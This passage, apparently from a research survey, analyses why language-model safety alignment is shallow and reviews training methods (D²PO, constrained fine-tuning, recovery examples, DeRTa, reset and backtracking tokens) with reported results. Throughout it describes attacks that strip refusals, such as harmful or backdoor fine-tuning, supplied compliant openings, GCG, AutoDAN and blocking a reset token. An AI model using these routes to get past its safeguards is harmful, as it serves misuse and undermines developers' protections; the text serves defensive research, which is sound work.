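The result in the last column held in five writing orders, including right to left and random, with rates of 0.6% to 1.3%. KL divergence from the base model also stayed high through the late steps, where the tests with blanks show that the model had become safer.

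After the training, LLaDA's average maths score fell by less than one point. The share it answered of 70 long, safe requests that look harmful fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, but a newer version of LLaDA answered more of them after the training.

### What "early" means

These results count against Bach and colleagues' proposal that the effect of safety training weakens along a response because later tokens depend on longer chains of earlier ones. Diffusion models don't learn from left to right, yet the difference between their base and aligned versions still shrinks as more of the response is filled in, even in random order.

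These results fit better with a lack of suitable training examples. When developers hide parts of an ordinary refusal, the visible text still comes from a refusal. The model learns to complete refusals from any fragment, but it is never trained to fill the blanks in a half-written harmful answer with something safe. That would explain why ordinary refusals lowered the rate in the last column by only about three points, while examples of stopping lowered it to almost zero, even though position was the same in both cases.

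Lyu and colleagues' point that models continue whatever is already there also applies to diffusion and reasoning models. In a diffusion model, text influences what comes before it as well as what comes after, so a sentence near the end can change earlier ones. In a distilled reasoning model, one opening sentence can determine the direction of the whole chain of thought.

Young's account needs only a small change. Expected harm can be conditioned on any set of tokens already written:

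$$h_k = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_{S_k}\,]$$

where $S_k$ is the set of positions filled after $k$ steps. The jumps still average to zero, so the harm horizon depends on the order of writing and can fall anywhere in the text. In a reasoning model it can fall anywhere in the chain, and reinforcement learning can keep improving the reasoning for as long as the outcome remains open. The gradual narrowing in gpt-oss-20b is what one would expect from a model with a late horizon, though one model can't establish the link.

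The decision falls where the model could still plausibly comply or refuse, so order alone doesn't explain its position. Yin and colleagues found the cliff at the start of a reasoning model's answer, which comes late in the response but is where the model switches from one kind of text to another. Zhang and colleagues could bring back refusals deep in a harmful answer by inserting the assistant header. The model in *ShallowDefend*, which assesses a request before deciding, differed most from its unaligned counterpart at the decision token. An ordinary chat model can usually go from complying to refusing, or the reverse, only in the first few tokens, but a reasoning model can have one such point at the start of its reasoning and another at the start of its answer.

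## What does training gain by treating the first tokens differently?

Whether an ordinary chat model refuses depends mostly on its first few tokens. Researchers have tried both concentrating training on those tokens and stopping later training from changing them. Favouring early tokens in preference training seems to improve ordinary answers a little. Protecting them during fine-tuning keeps a model refusing after most of the attacks tested, but its alignment remains shallow.

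### Preference training with fading weights

Shao and colleagues call their version of DPO D²PO. It multiplies each token's term by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the token's position:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \sum_t \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^w_t \mid x, y^w_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w_t \mid x, y^w_{<t})} - \sum_t \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_t \mid x, y^l_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l_t \mid x, y^l_{<t})} \right)$$

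With $\gamma$ = 1, D²PO is ordinary DPO. Shao and colleagues got their best results with $\gamma$ around 0.98, which halves the weight about every 34 tokens (ln 0.5 / ln 0.98 ≈ 34.3). In a very long response, the first 50 tokens get 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of the total weight. Token 200 has a weight of about 0.02. So D²PO learns mainly from the first paragraph of a response, which is much longer than the few tokens that decide whether the model refuses.

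Shao and colleagues give two reasons for favouring early tokens. When they compared three models before and after DPO, the KL divergence was largest at the start of the response. The models also assigned higher probabilities to later tokens, up to 0.9, which leaves less to improve there. The KL result is weak support because it shows where DPO changes a model, not where a change would help.

They also prove an upper bound on how far a model trained this way can fall short of an ideal one. Write $H$ for the length of the response, $R$ for the largest possible reward per token, $d$ for the average distance between the two models' predictions (from 0 to 1), and $S$ for the sum of the weights. The bound is then

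$$2R\,\big[(H - S) + S^2 d\,\big], \qquad S = \frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

A smaller $\gamma$ lowers $S$, which increases the first term of the bound and decreases the second. Shao and colleagues conclude that some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 must be best. For a fixed $d$, the bound is lowest at $S = 1/(2d)$, so their conclusion holds only if $d$ lies between $1/(2H)$ and 1/2. The bound also allows the same maximum reward at every position, so it isn't evidence that early tokens matter more, and the case for D²PO depends on its results.

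### The gain over DPO

In the main comparison, each model wrote five responses to every prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a training pair. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, the 805 questions from the earlier preference experiments, and on Arena-Hard, 500 harder technical queries. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for response length on AlpacaEval 2.

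| Training | AlpacaEval 2: Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B | Mistral-NeMo 12B | Arena-Hard: Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B | Mistral-NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 47.2 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 44.1 | 46.5 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 47.6 | 53.4 | 53.3 | 42.4 | 56.7 | 59.0 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 49.9 | 57.1 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 65.2 | 63.6 |
| D²PO, β = 0.1, γ = 0.98 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 62.1 | 47.3 | 66.4 | 62.3 |

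The D²PO gains reported in the abstract, 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.3 to 9.7 on Arena-Hard, are over DPO with β = 0.1. Compared with the β = 0.01 baseline in the appendix, D²PO gains 2.7 to 4.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, while on Arena-Hard it gains 2.1 and 1.2 points with two of the models and loses 1.3 with the third. Each win rate has a sampling error of about two points.

The comparison with DPO at β = 0.01 is the fairer one, because D²PO shrinks most weights and the same β therefore has a much weaker effect. For a 400-token response, β times the sum of the weights is 0.1 × 400 = 40 in DPO with β = 0.1, about 0.1 × 50 = 5 in D²PO, and 0.01 × 400 = 4 in DPO with β = 0.01. A smaller total lets a model move further from its reference before the loss flattens out, and DPO benefited from that without any change in how it treats positions.

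D²PO's weights are even smaller in practice, because Shao and colleagues start the decay at the beginning of the prompt. The first token of the response has a weight of 0.36 after a 50-token prompt and 0.05 after a 150-token prompt. The prompt scales all the weights in a response by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change, but examples with long prompts count for less. When Shao and colleagues started the decay at the response instead, D²PO still beat DPO but did clearly worse than the default version. They conclude that the scaling factor is very important, which means that part of D²PO's advantage doesn't come from how it treats early tokens.

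Four people also compared the D²PO-trained Gemma model's answers with a DPO model's, judging 200 pairs on each benchmark. They preferred D²PO in 67% of the pairs on AlpacaEval 2 and 69% on Arena-Hard, counting ties as half. The DPO model presumably used β = 0.1, as in the paper's main experiments.

### Shorter answers

D²PO's answers were also 12% shorter than those of DPO at β = 0.01 for Llama and 14% shorter for Mistral, but equally long for Gemma. Without the adjustment for length, D²PO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was slightly below DPO's for Llama (47.4% against 48.3%) and Mistral (57.3% against 58.8%). Its advantage on those two models is therefore that it does nearly as well with shorter answers.

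*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) traces DPO's preference for long answers to the difference in total weight between the two responses in a pair. If the preferred response has 500 tokens and the rejected one 300, DPO gives the preferred response 200 more units of weight. If the weights instead shrink by a factor of $\gamma$ = 0.98 with each token, the difference is about 0.1. Any method that evened out the totals should reduce the bias, whether or not it favoured early tokens.

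SimPO averages over the tokens of each response and uses no reference model. A version of D²PO that also uses no reference model beat SimPO by 2.4 to 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 0.7 to 4.2 on Arena-Hard. This is the best evidence in the paper that favouring early tokens helps in itself, but it isn't conclusive, because SimPO also differs in requiring a minimum gap between the scores of the two responses.

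Shao and colleagues repeated the main comparison on response pairs that other models had written. D²PO again beat DPO, by 2.2 to 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, but this time its answers were longer than DPO's for all three models. Shorter answers therefore can't explain every gain, though the weaker effective β still might.

### More weight on late tokens, or none

If early tokens matter most, training that favours late ones should hurt performance. With $\gamma$ = 1.01, which gives later tokens more weight, all three models scored about as badly on AlpacaEval 2 as before training (38.3%, 48.1% and 48.1%). With $\gamma$ = 1.02, training collapsed for Gemma and Mistral. Shao and colleagues take this as proof that early tokens are crucial.

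But the total weight changed here too, this time upward. With $\gamma$ = 1.01, the last token of a 400-token response has a weight of about 54, and the average weight is 13. A β of 0.1 then acts like a β of 1.3, which holds a model so close to its reference that it hardly learns. This would explain why the scores ended up within two points of where they started. A test of position alone would need weights that rise along the response while their sum stays the same.

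Shao and colleagues also tried a version in which only the head of the response counts. Tokens up to a cut-off have full weight and the rest have none. They write that this version does worse than ordinary DPO. Their own tables for Gemma support that only for one of the two DPO baselines:

| Training, Gemma-2 9B | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 53.4 | 56.7 |
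| Head only | 54.7 | 57.4 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 57.1 | 65.2 |
| D²PO, exponential decay | 59.7 | 66.4 |
| Power-law decay | 57.7 | 71.2 |

The head-only version is slightly ahead of DPO with β = 0.1, the baseline behind the paper's headline gains, and well behind DPO with β = 0.01. Training that ignores the later tokens therefore does as well as DPO only if β = 0.1 is the baseline. With β = 0.01 as the baseline, D²PO's advantage is only a few points. Both comparisons need the same baseline.

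Power-law decay has the best Arena-Hard score in the table. It falls steeply at first and then levels off, so late tokens keep more of their weight. The model trained this way also wrote longer answers. Its score and the poor results of the head-only version suggest that later tokens contain useful signal. The experiments with shortened preference data also suggest this, since performance did not drop at half length but dropped considerably at a quarter.

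### Weights that depend on content

Newer methods mostly choose weights without regard to position. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe D²PO's decay as a heuristic that ignores the tokens' content. They have the model judge which of two responses is better and weight each token by how much the model attends to it when giving its verdict. Models tend to attend heavily to the first token whatever it is, so Huang and colleagues reset its weight to the average. They justify this by noting that, in the data they inspected, the opening tokens were usually unimportant stock phrases. The heaviest weights went to words such as "True", "No" and "doesn't".

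This conflicts with D²PO less than it seems to, because the first 50 tokens of an ordinary response often contain the answer itself, even though the opening phrase may contain nothing worth learning. Refusals are different because the model declines the request in the stock opening phrase.

*GAW-PO* (2026) only lowers weights, reducing the penalty on a token of the rejected response when penalizing it would probably interfere with the preferred behaviour. *Se-DPO* (2026) questions fixed weights of any kind, because it finds that the tokens with the largest learned rewards early in training overlap only 56% with those late in training. This is a bigger problem for a fixed list of important tokens than for $\gamma^t$, since the important tokens could change while most of them stay near the start.

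### No evidence on safety

Shao and colleagues didn't test any of their models on harmful requests. Their other benchmarks cover knowledge, maths, common sense and following instructions, and the results don't fully support the claim that D²PO doesn't compromise general abilities. D²PO lowered Llama's accuracy on school maths problems from 78.5% to 72.0%, though DPO lowered it further, to 70.5%.

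There is little reason to expect D²PO to deepen alignment. If a developer used it on pairs of refusals and harmful answers, the 100th token of a harmful answer would get about 13% of the first token's weight. DPO's penalty on late harmful tokens already does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse, and D²PO would weaken that penalty.

### How fine-tuning removes refusals

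Protecting the first tokens is more directly relevant to safety. Some companies let customers fine-tune aligned models on their own data, which can produce a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. At 64 examples per step, six steps are fewer than four passes through the data. The KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on text the fine-tuned model wrote, was largest over the first few tokens.

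Harmless data can have a similar effect. Aligned models often start ordinary answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in a dataset for writing database queries start directly with the query. The model assigns that opening a very low probability, so the first tokens again produce a large gradient. Ten steps on such data raised Llama's harmful-response rate to 13.6%, and ten steps on a set of dialogue summaries raised it to 22.1%. After more than 600 steps, the rates were only slightly higher, at 14.9% and 25.5%.

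Qi and colleagues suggest that these large early updates also disturb the model's refusal openings. The timing is consistent with this, since almost all the damage occurred while the gradients at the first tokens were largest. However, gradients at other positions may also be larger early in training, so the timing alone doesn't show that the first-token updates caused the damage.

### A brake on the first five tokens

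To protect the openings, Qi and colleagues replaced the ordinary fine-tuning loss with

$$L = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\left( \beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens 2 to 5, and 0.1 for all later ones.

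The gradient shows what this does. Let $\Delta_t$ be $\log \pi_{\text{aligned}} - \log \pi_\theta$ for the training token at position $t$. It starts at zero and becomes negative as fine-tuning makes that token more likely. Each term of the loss equals $\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log(1 + e^{\beta_t \Delta_t})$, and its derivative with respect to $\Delta_t$ is $2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t)$. Since $\Delta_t$ falls by exactly as much as $\log \pi_\theta$ rises, the gradient is

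$$-\,w_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t)$$

This is the ordinary SFT gradient with each token's term multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and changes during training. Suppose the aligned model gives the next token of a harmful answer a probability of 1 in 10,000. The table shows the weight on that token as fine-tuning raises its probability.

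| Probability now | $\Delta$ | Weight at token 1 (β = 0.5) | Weight at tokens 2–5 (β = 2) | Weight at later tokens (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.4 in 10,000 | −2 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| almost 1 | −9.2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.57 |

At tokens 2 to 5, learning has almost stopped by the time the token is seven times as likely as before, and a model that writes it 7 times in 10,000 will still nearly always refuse. Later in the response, the constraint barely slows learning. The weight never becomes negative, so the loss can limit the rise in a harmful token's probability but doesn't reverse it.

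### What the constraint protects

Because every weight starts at 1, a large first step could break the refusals before the constraint takes effect. Qi and colleagues therefore combined it with a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Their main results compare ordinary fine-tuning without a warm-up to constrained fine-tuning with one. An appendix separates the two changes for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose harmful-response rate was at most 1.7% before fine-tuning:

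| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Harmful answers after a secret trigger phrase | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

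(The third row gives the rate on requests that include the trigger phrase.)

The constraint adds protection against the three attacks that a warm-up alone can't provide. On the harmless datasets, the warm-up alone provides nearly all the protection, and for dialogue summaries the constraint alone provides almost none. Qi and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the constraint, which is right for attacks but not for harmless data. A company worried only about accidental damage could get most of the benefit by starting with a lower learning rate.

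The combined method also worked on Gemma, lowering the rates after the three attacks from 81.6–83.6% to 1.9–9.1%. Harmless fine-tuning had done little damage to Gemma even without the method.

Performance on the customer's task was usually only slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama's score fell from 51.7 to 50.1 on summaries and from 99.1 to 98.5 on database queries. It fell further on school maths, from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma lost at most 0.6 points on any of the three tasks.

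To test whether the position of the constraint matters, Qi and colleagues used the same $\beta$ for every token. With 0.1, the harmful answers raised Llama's rate to 86.2%, almost as high as without any constraint. With 2, the rate was only 0.5%, but accuracy on school maths fell to 2.1%. The most useful comparison is with 0.5, which leaves the constraint on the first token unchanged, loosens it on the next four and tightens it on the rest. The rates after the three attacks rose from 4.6%, 8.1% and 10.9% to 7.2%, 17.1% and 24.3%. A strong constraint on tokens 2 to 5 therefore protected the model more than a moderate one on all later tokens.

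This supports the idea that those four tokens matter a great deal for refusals. Qi and colleagues didn't run the stricter test of protecting four tokens in the middle of the response instead.

### Protection that depends on shallow alignment

The constraint works because refusals are decided early. It keeps the model's first five tokens close to what they were before fine-tuning, and a base model could finish the refusal from there. After the fifth token, the loss trains the model on harmful answers almost as strongly as ordinary fine-tuning does. The resulting model may still start by refusing but be more willing than before to continue a harmful answer that someone else begins.

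The reported rates can't rule this out, because Qi and colleagues tested the constrained models on requests without a harmful prefix. Even before fine-tuning, a harmful prefix of five tokens often led Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply. Nothing about the constraint suggests that the model would resist such prefixes better after fine-tuning, and training on harmful data may make it resist them less. Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's alignment beyond the protected tokens.

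Qi and colleagues present the experiment partly as further evidence that alignment is shallow, and they say their methods may not be a perfect defence. They also applied the constraint to a version of Llama they had trained to recover from harmful beginnings, and the combination wasn't consistently better than the constraint alone.

Still, preserving a shallow refusal can be worthwhile. The constraint is useful only to a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, because anyone with the model's weights can use the ordinary loss instead. That company usually also controls whether customers may write the start of a response. If it forbids this, customers lose the most direct way to bypass the first five tokens, though a cleverly written prompt may still get the model to open with something other than a refusal.

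One alternative is to protect certain tokens at every position. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for tokens that an aligned model favours more than its base model when refusing harmful requests. The top ten included "I", "cannot", "provide" and "but". When they raised the logits of the top 50 throughout the base model's responses, its harmful-response rate fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising 50 random tokens had no such effect. During fine-tuning, they penalized the model for departing from the aligned model's probabilities for these tokens anywhere in the response.

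A penalty for departing from the aligned model's probabilities may give little protection later in a response, because that model's own alignment is shallow. To compute the penalty at token 50 of a harmful training example, the aligned model has to process the 49 harmful tokens before it, and by then it may no longer be likely to refuse. The penalty would then preserve its tendency to continue the harmful response. Wang and colleagues therefore mix in a second set of probabilities, which the aligned model computes from the response alone, without the user's request. They found that these probabilities are less affected by the harmful text.

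With up to 10% harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, the method kept harmful-response rates between 5.75% and 9.27% on StrongREJECT and between 13.5% and 29.5% on HarmBench, across four model families. Accuracy on the customer's task was about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. The HarmBench rates are still high, so covering every position didn't solve the problem. But the second set of probabilities addresses a problem that a position weight can't, which is that the aligned model's usual predictions late in a harmful answer aren't worth preserving.

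### Giving later tokens more weight

If alignment is too shallow, the opposite approach seems natural. Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, proposes an SFT loss whose weights rise along the response:

$$w_t = 1 + \alpha\, \frac{t}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the response and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the weights rise. Wang trains models on a series of text-classification tasks, and the goal is for them to remember the earlier tasks, not to make them safer. In this paper, "alignment" means that the model's output matches the right answer for a task, and "depth" is the number of consecutive tokens, counted from the start, for which a similarity score stays above 0.7.

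Wang reports that depth rose from about 3 tokens to between 12.5 and 14.2, and that the share of performance lost on earlier tasks fell from 11.0–12.5% to 2.2–3.1%. But the training combined the rising weights with two other changes, and the paper doesn't test the weights alone. One of the other changes penalizes differences in the similarity score between neighbouring tokens, so it acts directly on the score that defines depth. The outputs were only about 10 to 20 tokens long. Wang also says the models were fine-tuned with Ollama, a program for running models that isn't made for training them, so it's unclear how the experiments worked.

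The weights don't fit Wang's own explanation either. Like Bach and colleagues, Wang argues that gradients shrink along a response, and estimates that each token's gradient is 0.6 to 0.7 times the previous one. At 0.65, the gradient at token 10 would be about 48 times smaller than at token 1. With $\alpha$ = 1, the weight at most doubles, which is far too little to close that gap.

For safety training, the content of the later tokens is the bigger problem. If Lyu and colleagues are right that the late tokens of a refusal produce little gradient, doubling it changes little. That gradient mostly teaches the model how to word a refusal it has already begun. Giving these tokens more weight would reinforce the wording, but the training data would still contain no examples of stopping partway through a harmful answer.

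Giving later tokens more weight might be more useful when they contain something the model needs to learn. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, Deng and colleagues got better results from favouring later tokens than from favouring early ones. A calculation can still go wrong near its end, whereas little is usually left to decide by the end of a plain refusal.

Training can also affect later tokens without weighting them by position. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes how training progresses through its examples and measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe response becomes compared with an unaligned model. Over positions 20 to 100, the average drop in log-probability rose from 3.3 to 9.0. A drop of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and a drop of 9.0 makes it about 8,100 times less likely.

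That drop applies to only one wording, so the model could still continue with a different harmful sentence. The paper also reports that the models resisted harmful prefixes better, which is more direct evidence that they had learned to abandon a harmful response partway through.

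## How are models trained to recover after a harmful beginning?

Weighting tokens by position can't teach a model to break off a harmful answer if no training example shows one being broken off. Several groups have therefore written examples that do, or changed the loss to teach the model to stop partway. The resulting models, nearly all small and open, usually stop when a tester starts a harmful answer for them. They are less reliable when an attack changes the prompt, and some begin to refuse harmless requests.

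### Refusals that begin late

Qi and colleagues built recovery examples from 256 triplets, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. For each example they drew a number $k$, which was 0 half the time and from 1 to 100 otherwise. The model learned to write the refusal directly after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, so $k = 0$ gives an ordinary refusal. An example with a larger $k$ might read "First, insert the tension wrench I cannot help with that."

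They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with the loss

$$L = 0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

In the second term, $x'$ is an ordinary instruction and $y'$ is the model's response to it from before this training, so the term discourages unrelated changes. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model is never trained to write them.

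This is very little data. In one pass through the triplets, about 128 have a harmful prefix, so the model sees each of the 100 possible lengths about once. The harmful-response rates still fell sharply:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 harmful tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 harmful tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
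| Unusual sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Unusual sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Optimized prompt (GCG), HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized prompt (GCG), AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The results for sampling settings matter because they cover harmful answers that the model starts by itself, with no inserted text. This sometimes happens because the settings make unlikely tokens more likely. The trained model seems able to recover from these openings too, though it may also start fewer of them.

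The method helps less against GCG, an automated attack that appends a string of characters to the request, optimized to make the model open its response with compliance. The ability to recover from such an opening may not be enough, because the string stays in the prompt and can affect every token the model writes, including those where it would have to start refusing. An inserted prefix, by contrast, leaves the request unchanged.

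The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, a drop about the size of the sampling error. Few ordinary instructions look dangerous, so this result doesn't rule out more refusals of harmless requests that do. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmless data, it lost less of its safety than the original did, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the training.

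### "Sorry" at every position

A recovery example switches from harmful text to refusal only once. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, train the model to make that switch at every token of a harmful answer. They had found that aligned models hardly ever start refusing late in a response. When they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 800 attack prompts, 478 responses contained a refusal word within the first five tokens, and only two contained one later.

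Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training or DeRTa, has a loss with two terms:

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\leq k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

The first term is a recovery example like those of Qi and colleagues, except that $k$ can be as large as the length of the harmful answer. The second trains the model to write "sorry" after each token of the harmful answer. A 200-token answer therefore trains the model to switch at 200 points instead of one.

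Yuan and colleagues trained base models on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary instructions, then had people judge the responses to six kinds of attack. These are the harmful-response rates for Llama-3-70B with each part of the loss:

| Attack | Ordinary refusals | With harmful prefixes | With "sorry" at every position | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template removed | 95.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
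| Request hidden in a coding task | 86.0% | 88.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Request rewritten until it works (PAIR) | 76.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% |
| Average of all six attacks | 70.6% | 47.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |

Training with harmful prefixes alone gave no protection against the coding attack or PAIR. In the coding attack, the harmful request becomes apparent only as the model completes the code, so a refusal has to come late. DPO on the same safe and harmful answers didn't help against the coding attack, which still succeeded 87.5% of the time. So training on harmful answers isn't enough, and one switch from harmful to safe text per example doesn't seem to be enough either.

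The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the second term also puts far more total weight on refusing. At $t = 1$, this term trains the model to give an ordinary refusal right after the prompt. But the model did learn to refuse late. With this term in the loss, 22.3% of responses contained a refusal word after the 30th token.

A model can give dangerous instructions before it refuses. Yuan and colleagues therefore recounted the harmful responses for the full method, this time including any response with a harmful step, even if the model then refused. The average rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%, so the model had rarely given harmful steps before refusing.

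### Taking back the whole response

When a model apologizes halfway through a harmful answer, the response still contains the harmful first half. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models a special reset token they can write to withdraw that text and start again. The software returns only what follows the token. The discarded text remains in the model's context, where it may help the model identify what went wrong.

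Training has two stages. In the first, a safety classifier checks random prefixes of a harmful answer until it finds one that is already unsafe. The model then learns by SFT to follow that prefix with a reset and a safe response. The second stage is DPO with two kinds of pairs:

| Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|
| start of a harmful answer, reset, safe answer | the whole harmful answer |
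| safe answer | start of the safe answer, reset, harmful answer |

Each pair in the first row includes a good response that begins badly, which ordinary DPO data lack. Both responses in a pair start with the same tokens, so the terms for those tokens cancel in the DPO loss. Training on the pair therefore doesn't make the harmful opening more likely, and the model learns only how to continue after it.

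After SFT alone, Llama-3-8B used the reset in only 0.2% of its responses to 1,033 harmful requests. Adding DPO raised this to 49.9%. Qi and colleagues succeeded with SFT alone, but they started from a model that could already refuse, while Zhang, Chi and colleagues started from a base model and a token that had no meaning yet.

The table compares Llama-3-8B with a model trained on the same data without resets.

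| Attack | Harmful responses, ordinary training | Harmful responses, with resets | Responses with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |
| Compliant opening supplied | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| GCG adapted to prevent resets | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |

Models can still give harmful answers after a reset when attacked with AutoDAN, which automatically varies jailbreak prompts that people have written. The model didn't reset in 15.5% of the AutoDAN responses, but 37% were harmful, so in at least 21.5% of responses it reset and gave a harmful answer anyway. Zhang, Chi and colleagues say that responses after a reset are almost always safe, which may be true without an attack but can't be true here. A reset lets the model start its answer again from the first token, much as re-inserting the assistant header does,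 but the jailbreak is still in the prompt.

GCG was also more effective than supplying the opening, even though GCG first has to get the model to write a compliant opening itself. Zhang, Chi and colleagues suspect that the strange string GCG adds to the prompt puts the model in a state unlike anything in its training. That would also explain why GCG was the hardest test for Qi and colleagues' model.

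Resets helped most when the model generated many responses to each request. With ten responses per request, the ordinary Llama model gave at least one harmful answer to 66% of requests, compared with 16% for the model with resets.

All these results assume that the attacker can't block the reset token, but anyone who runs an open model can set the token's probability to zero.

### Deleting only the harmful part

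*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that starting over is wasteful when one sentence in a long answer is bad, so it lets the model return to any point in its response and replace what follows. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) simplified the idea in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*. Their model writes one token for the kind of violation and another for the number of tokens to remove, and the software removes that many from what the user sees.

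To create training data, they start with a good answer and insert a harmful passage somewhere in the middle. They then know exactly how much the model should delete and how the answer should continue. (The formula in the paper leaves the harmful passage out of the model's input, which would teach it to delete text that isn't there. This is presumably a slip.)

Reinforcement learning follows, with another language model as the judge:

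| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes nothing harmful and deletes nothing | +1 |
| Writes something harmful and leaves it in | −1 |
| Deletes the harmful part and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes the harmful part but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes something harmless | −0.5 |

These numbers set a threshold for deleting a passage. Suppose a passage is harmful with probability $q$, the rest of the response is fine, and the model always continues well after a deletion. Leaving the passage in gives an average reward of $1 - 2q$, and deleting it gives $q - 0.5(1 - q)$. The two are equal at $q = 3/7$, so the model should delete a passage if it is more than about 43% likely to be harmful. A developer who worries more about false alarms could raise the threshold by increasing the penalty for deleting a harmless passage.

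When Sel and colleagues inserted harmful content partway through responses, five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models continued harmfully in 68–81% of cases. Reinforcement learning with no reward for deleting lowered the rate only to 61–72%, which is consistent with ordinary reinforcement learning giving a model little practice in recovering. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the deletion examples lowered the rate to 3–6%, and the full method did about equally well, at 3–7%.

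On plain harmful requests, with no inserted beginning, the rate of harmful responses was 24% to 28% originally, 14% to 17% after SFT and 1% to 2% after the full method, which adds reinforcement learning. Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also teaches the model not to write harmful content in the first place, but their own test gives little support for this. When they blocked the deletion tokens in one trained model, its rate rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the original 24%. The model seems to start harmful answers nearly as often as before, then delete them. Training doesn't discourage this, because a corrected violation receives the same reward as a clean response.

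They also report that GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 4.7%. This comparison needs checking because the "before" and "after" rates may come from different models. The table doesn't name a model, and all four of its "before" rates, for GCG and for sampling settings, match to the decimal those that Qi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### Pushing further away from the base model

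The methods so far show the model examples of recovery. Bach and colleagues instead consider the model's safety training incomplete and try to finish it by pushing the aligned model further from its base model wherever harmful text has already begun.

Their loss again has two parts. The first trains the model to imitate a teacher whose logits exaggerate the effect of alignment:

$$\text{teacher} = 1.2 \times \text{aligned} - 0.2 \times \text{base}$$

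If the aligned model gives "sorry" a logit of 3 and the base model gives it 1, the teacher's logit is 3.4. If another token has an aligned logit of 2 and a base logit of 4, the teacher's logit for it is 1.6. The gap between the two tokens is 1 in the aligned model and 1.8 in the teacher, so "sorry" is more likely relative to the other token in the teacher.

After a harmful beginning, the second part finds the 100 tokens that the base model scores highest relative to the aligned model, and penalizes the square of each one's logit. This penalty pushes each logit toward zero, so it lowers a logit of 4 but raises a logit of −3, which is odd for a method meant to suppress tokens. The penalty also changes when the same amount is added to every logit, even though the model's probabilities stay the same.

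The training helped all the same, though by very different amounts. These are harmful-response rates after a full harmful opening, alongside scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test:

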